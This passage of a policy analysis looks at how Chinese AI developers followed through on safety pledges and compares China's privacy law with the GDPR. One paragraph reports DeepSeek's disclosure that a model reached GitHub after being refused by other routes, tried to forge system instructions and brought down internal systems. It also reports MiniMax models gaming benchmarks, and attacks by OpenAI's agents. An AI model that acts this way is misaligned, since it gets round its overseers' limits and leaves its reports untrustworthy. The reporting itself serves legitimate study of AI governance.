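| Alibaba | Yes | No | Added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed |
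| Moonshot AI | No | No | Reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

A system card is a developer's report on what a model can do, how it performed in safety tests and what safeguards it has. Thorbecke says Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of frontier risks in one. Thorbecke doesn't name the testers or give their results, for Tencent or DeepSeek, or say how much hacking ability Moonshot removed. The column is good evidence that the companies took these steps, but not that their models were safe.

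Some of these measures were worse for business than others. Moonshot made its product worse at something customers might pay for, which a company interested only in appearances would be reluctant to do. Alibaba kept a model closed, which may protect the public but also helps its sales.

According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for up to two weeks while it made the model harder to use for attacks. The model would block higher-risk requests, and a programme called Cybersecurity Trusted Access would limit its most sensitive offensive capabilities to verified users. Inc. Russia says Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to give safety as a reason for delaying a release. The delay is short, though, and the access rules apply only to people who use the model on Z.ai's own servers.

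Some companies had also become more candid about how their models misbehave. Alex Colville, an analyst at ASPI, reviewed the technical papers Chinese laboratories published in 2026 and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming. DeepSeek reported that a model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being refused access by other routes, tried to forge system instructions, and brought down internal systems. A company that only wanted to look safe would have had little reason to publish this, though it might have wanted other researchers to credit its honesty.

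DeepSeek had failed the safety index a few months earlier. MiniMax, which signed both pledges, was the least transparent of the companies Colville compared. It described its models gaming mathematics and chat tests but didn't say whether they had tried to leave their test environments. Signing either pledge doesn't seem to predict how candid a company is.

### Stronger models, buyers or regulators

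Tencent probably borrowed the format of its system card. American developers were already publishing such documents, and CAICT used the English phrase "Model/System Card" in January 2026 when it described METR's work with Anthropic and OpenAI. But Tencent could have copied the format at any time after signing the pledge, so borrowing does not explain why the card appeared in 2026.

One possible trigger is the growing power of the models. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic abilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai then claimed that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software vulnerabilities, but admitted that it trailed American rivals on ExploitBench, which tests offensive ability. Tencent announced that a preview of Hy4 had helped with its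 own development, calling this an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop".

Z.ai and Moonshot both focused on cyberattacks, where Chinese models had just become much more capable. This shared focus is consistent with parallel invention. Moonshot took its precaution without having signed a pledge.

Foreign buyers may have mattered too. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. A bank in Singapore or Frankfurt choosing between models might well ask for safety documents like those American sellers provide. It might also notice that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did in tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

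This explanation fits DeepSeek less well, which the Asia Society describes as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. It also doesn't explain why Z.ai gave safety so much space in the Chinese version of its GLM-5.3 announcement, which foreign customers were unlikely to read.

Chinese readers of that version would have included officials. Thorbecke reports that the government had recently announced plans for legislation covering AI's whole life cycle, and companies may have wanted to show they were already acting. TC260's Framework 3.0 is a less likely trigger. It isn't binding, and it came out in September, probably after Z.ai announced its measures. Z.ai's announcement mentions that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 the month before to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents, so the announcement most likely dates from August.

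Stronger models are the best single explanation, because they account for both the timing and the attention to hacking. Buyers and regulators probably influenced how much each company published and for whom. The pledges explain the least, since their terms hadn't changed for a year. They may still have helped indirectly, if companies that appointed safety leaders in 2025 had someone ready to organise a review or commission a test.

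### Why weak compliance doesn't prove a show

A company that signs a pledge for appearances will do little afterwards, but a sincere one may also do little if the pledge has no deadline or penalty. If one developer publishes embarrassing test results while its rivals publish nothing, customers may conclude that its model is the dangerous one. Even a company that wants everyone to disclose can have good reason to wait for the others. Smaller firms may also lack the specialists needed to test for biological or loss-of-control risks.

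Suppose the chance of weak compliance is 90% if companies signed for show and 70% if they were sincere but faced no enforcement. Observing weak compliance would then raise the probability that they signed for show from 50% to only 56%. These numbers are invented, but the Western record suggests that sincere companies are likely to comply weakly without enforcement. Several of the companies there that wrote the most detailed safety policies have since retreated from them, and few people think they wrote those policies to impress foreigners.

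Some of the failures are also odd for companies trying to impress a foreign audience. The Seoul framework was Zhipu AI's most visible obligation to foreign governments, and a short document in English would have satisfied many observers. DeepSeek and Alibaba could have answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in a few days. The signalling account predicts that companies will seek publicity and avoid burdensome measures, but these companies passed up publicity that required little effort. The account better fits CAICT, which launched the revised pledge in front of famous foreign scientists while most of its members' disclosures remained generic.

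The Chinese pledge is also harder to check than some Western ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) scored 16 companies' public behaviour against a detailed rubric for the eight White House commitments. Someone could write a similar rubric for the Chinese pledge, but it couldn't cover baselines that companies keep private.

Chinese rules can keep even a willing company from disclosing. Z.ai built a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said that the ledger listed only those already public. It later disappeared from the company's website, where Z.ai now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that such channels last only as long as the government allows them. Companies must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities,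 but need not tell the public. American law has no comprehensive disclosure requirement either, but in July 2026 Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, told the public about it before OpenAI did. Colville thinks that disclosure by either the developer or the victim is less reliable in China. Outsiders might therefore count a Chinese company as disclosing nothing even if it had reported a serious failure to the authorities as the law requires.

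## An earlier case: China's privacy law and the GDPR

China's 2021 privacy law is a better documented case of Chinese drafters using a foreign model. Parts of it closely follow the EU's GDPR, and officials told legislators that some of it drew on foreign law.

The European model, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. It governs how companies and public bodies use information about people in the EU, gives those people rights over that information, and allows independent authorities to fine organisations that break the rules.

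China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021 and applies to both companies and state bodies. It was the country's first comprehensive privacy law. Consumer, criminal and cybersecurity laws had previously covered parts of the subject.

### The two laws, article by article

The Chinese provisions in the table come from Creemers and Webster's (2021) translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (Li and Chen, 2023) matches many of them to articles of the GDPR.

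| Subject | GDPR | Chinese law | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial reach | Art. 3: also covers foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour | Art. 3: also covers foreign organisations that provide products or services to people in China or analyse their activities | Near-identical |
| Legal bases for processing | Art. 6: consent, contract, legal duty, vital interests, public task, legitimate interests | Art. 13: consent, contract or staff management, legal duty, emergencies, news reporting, information already public, other laws | Changed |
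| Individual rights | Arts. 13–20: information, access, correction, deletion, moving data to another provider | Arts. 44–48: much the same, but the CAC sets the conditions for moving data | Near-identical, with changes |
| Impact assessments | Art. 35: when processing is likely to create a high risk | Arts. 55–56: for listed activities, such as using sensitive data or sending data abroad | Similar |
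| Automated decisions | Art. 22: right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by machine | Art. 24: right to refuse such decisions; no unreasonable price discrimination | Similar, with a Chinese addition |
| Transfer abroad | Arts. 45–49: adequate protection in the other country, safeguards, or exceptions such as consent | Arts. 38–40: CAC assessment, certification or standard contract, with separate consent as well; some data must stay in China | Changed |
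| Maximum fine | Art. 83: €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Art. 66: 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover; managers also face fines and bans | Changed |
| Supervising authority | Arts. 51–52: independent authorities | Art. 60: the CAC coordinates ministries and local governments | Replaced |

The clause on territorial reach is some of the best evidence that China's privacy law borrowed from the GDPR. Li and Chen couldn't find similar phrases in earlier Chinese legislation. The European Commission had proposed the rule in 2012, and it appeared in a Chinese draft in 2020.

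The draft privacy law also departed from China's existing definition of personal information. Duan, Cai and Hu (2020), three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain in *《个人信息保护法（草案）》浅析* that the Cybersecurity Law and the Civil Code defined it as information that identifies someone. The draft broadened this to information "related to" an identified or identifiable person, which is close to the European wording. Duan and colleagues attribute the new definition, along with the territorial reach, the heavier fines and the wider choice of legal bases, to foreign models including the GDPR. Chinese precedent does not easily explain a definition that departed from it.

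Other similarities are weaker evidence of the GDPR's influence. Both laws limit data collection to what a stated purpose requires, but Li and Chen trace many such principles to guidelines that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued in 1980. They trace the exemption for purely personal or household use to a Swedish law of 1982. The comparison between the 2024 Commitments and the Seoul Commitments has the same problem, because many of their promises also appear in older pledges.

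The most important legal basis missing from China's law is "legitimate interests". Under the GDPR, a company can use it to process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. A shop might rely on it to screen orders for fraud. In China, the shop would need consent or another basis listed in Article 13. That article also accepts any circumstance "provided in laws and administrative regulations", so the government can add exceptions to this apparently stricter rule, but companies can't claim them on their own judgment.

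Li and Chen identify a subtler technique of keeping a European rule but making it vaguer. Both laws say that organisations should keep data no longer than necessary, but the Chinese law lets any administrative regulation override this limit, a much wider exception than the GDPR's.

### The Chinese additions

Article 40 requires operators of critical infrastructure, and anyone who handles more personal information than a limit set by the CAC, to store data inside the country (data localisation). They must pass a CAC security assessment before sending personal information abroad, unless an exemption applies. DigiChina's *Personal Data, Global Effects* notes that the draft of this article already went beyond the Cybersecurity Law.

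The law also lets the CAC blacklist foreign organisations that harm Chinese citizens' information rights or national security. If another country discriminates against China over the protection of personal information, China can respond in kind. These clauses treat data as a matter of relations between states and have little to do with an individual's control over it.

A very large internet platform must also set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, stop serving businesses on its platform that seriously break the rules, and publish regular reports on its social responsibility for personal information. It must also "accept society's supervision", a phrase that also appears in the AI alliance's 2019 self-discipline pledge.

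Under China's privacy law, state bodies must stay within their legal powers, but they needn't notify people if that would impede their work. Li and Chen think that on paper this isn't much different from the GDPR's treatment of public authorities. Supervision differs more. European supervisory authorities are independent of government, whereas the CAC is a state regulator and, according to Li and Chen, the same organisation as the Communist Party's cybersecurity office.

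### What the drafters said about foreign models

Chinese experts had been studying European law for years before official drafting began. According to Li and Chen, a 2005 draft commissioned by a State Council office and led by the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua followed the EU's earlier data protection directive in some respects. A 2017 draft led by the legislator Wu Xiaoling was clearly influenced by the GDPR.

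A third draft, by Zhang and Ge (2019), *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, drew on more varied sources. It cites Singapore and other foreign examples as sources for its rules on unwanted marketing calls. It already omitted legitimate interests, and its article on scope covers only processing inside China. But it would have eased transfers to countries with equivalent protection, much as the EU does, and let people ask search engines to remove outdated links about them. The final law has neither provision. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2021) notes that this draft was unofficial, so the official drafters may never have considered these provisions.

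European ideas also reached the privacy law indirectly, through a Chinese standard. The Personal Information Security Specification took effect in May 2018 and, although it wasn't binding, became the main reference for regulators. According to CSIS's *China’s Emerging Data Privacy System and GDPR*, the standard's drafters relied heavily on the GDPR but said they wanted something more permissive and "business friendly", partly to avoid holding back AI. Officials later drew on experience with Chinese standards when they wrote the privacy law.

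Official drafting began in 2018. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* names the main drafters as the legislature's legal office and the general office of the Party's cyberspace commission. The commission office's involvement helps explain the CAC's central role in the law.

The drafting record is in the official gazette, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Personal Information Protection Law* (2021). In October 2020 Liu Junchen, an official in the legislature's legal office, told legislators that the draft combined China's conditions with international experience. He named the OECD, the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC and the EU as sources of earlier rules, and said more than 140 countries and regions had laws on the subject. He didn't mention the GDPR by name. The record gives reasons for several individual provisions:

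| Provision | Entered the official text | Reason in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Reach over foreign organisations | First draft, October 2020 | The practice of other countries and regions |
| Public health emergencies as a legal basis | First draft, October 2020 | The use of data during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Duties of very large platforms | Second draft, April 2021 | Suggestions from government departments and experts |
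| Ban on unreasonable price discrimination | Third draft, August 2021 | Concern about companies that use data to overcharge customers |
| Staff management as a legal basis | Third draft, August 2021 | Requests from companies, experts and legislators |
| Right to move data to another provider | Third draft, August 2021 | Other countries' legislation |

The drafters borrowed selectively even within a single clause, the one on the right to move data. Some legislators, officials, experts and members of the public proposed taking this right from foreign law. The drafters agreed, but let the CAC decide when it would apply.

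Foreign companies had less success asking for alignment. In May 2021 the US-China Business Council, writing on behalf of more than 240 member companies, urged legislators to follow international frameworks as closely as possible. It asked them to delete the localisation rule, which it called inconsistent with both the GDPR and California's privacy law, but the legislators kept the rule.

### A European export or a Chinese third way

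The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels Effect" for the EU's ability to shape rules elsewhere. Companies that serve Europeans may follow EU rules everywhere, and foreign governments may copy those rules into their own laws. Li and Chen summarise her explanation of why governments copy the GDPR: they want data to flow freely to and from Europe, their large companies already comply, and the GDPR has prestige as a "gold standard".

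IPS Journal's *A Chinese law made in Europe* presents China's privacy law as a case of European influence. It reports that China at first seemed likely to follow the looser American approach but then moved towards the GDPR, and that the final text contains "virtually identical formulations". Han Xinhua, a Chinese law professor, told the journal that the GDPR had inspired much of the law. But before China passed the law, Bradford herself had doubted that European rules on paper would mean much in a country that uses data for social control.

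Pernot-Leplay (2020), in *China's Approach on Data Privacy Law*, describes a possible third way between the United States and the EU. He observes that China regulates privacy from companies differently from privacy from the state, and was already building strong consumer protections despite state surveillance. He also expected this "data privacy with Chinese characteristics" to influence China's later AI rules. He wrote before the first official draft of the privacy law came out, so the law's closeness to the GDPR could have proved him wrong. But China's rules on cross-border data transfers support his view, since Voss and Pernot-Leplay (2023), in *Navigating Stricter Data Privacy Rules for Cross-Border Data Transfers With China*, find that these rules mix privacy with national security.

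Li and Chen accept that Europe influenced China's privacy law but reject the idea that China was a passive recipient. They compare China to a spacecraft that uses a planet's gravity to gain speed before continuing on its own course. The GDPR offered ready-made legal concepts and legitimacy, which helped China legislate quickly after years of experiments in other areas of law. Li and Chen expect the state's security goals to determine how the law develops.

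Their enforcement evidence fits this view. The CAC had given little guidance on individual rights, so courts had to interpret them case by case, sometimes looking to European experience. The one major fine, on the ride-hailing company Didi, rested only partly on the privacy law. But these were early results, and a new regulator may take years to develop individual rights even if it intends to.

The export and third-way accounts mostly concern different parts of the law. European influence best explains the definition, the territorial reach and many of the individual rights, while Chinese priorities best explain the transfer rules and the choice of regulator. Li and Chen's phrase "selective borrowing" covers both. It also allows for a change of purpose. The law still protects people against companies, but many of the same articles give the state more control over data.

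### How the 2024 Commitments compare

The privacy law makes it more plausible that Chinese drafters would adapt a foreign structure to a different purpose, but it doesn't show that CAICT did so in 2024. Different institutions wrote the law and the AI commitments. Scholars also chose to study the law partly because its resemblance to the GDPR was so striking, so we can't use it to estimate how often Chinese drafters borrow.

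Aligning the law with Europe's could also reduce costs for Chinese companies with European customers, which already had to follow the GDPR. Li and Chen doubt that this mattered much to legislators, because Chinese surveillance made EU recognition of China's data protection unrealistic and digital services were a small part of trade. The Commitments offered even less commercial benefit, since signing them gave a company no legal access to any foreign market.

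The other difference is that the law has a drafting record. Neither its 74 articles nor the Commitments credit a foreign source, but Liu's speech and the committee reports give evidence of the law's origins. Liu's openness counts somewhat against Singer's argument that Chinese officials need to give foreign ideas domestic roots. Officials can evidently acknowledge foreign influence when they also stress China's own conditions.

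The privacy law's drafters kept some of the GDPR's most distinctive features and added state control. The Shanghai framework also kept the distinctive parts of its Western models, but the 2024 Commitments left out Seoul's thresholds. If CAICT's vaguer "baselines" started as those thresholds, they would be an example of the technique Li and Chen describe, except that the vagueness leaves discretion to companies instead of the state.

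The Commitments most closely resemble an earlier Chinese law, the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. Li and Chen describe it as a security law that also contained some data protection rules, including GDPR-like rights to correct and delete information. The Commitments likewise add a few internationally common promises to a larger set of Chinese security practices. This comparison suggests that any borrowing in 2024 was piecemeal, and that CAICT did not use the Seoul text as a template the way the privacy law's drafters used the GDPR.
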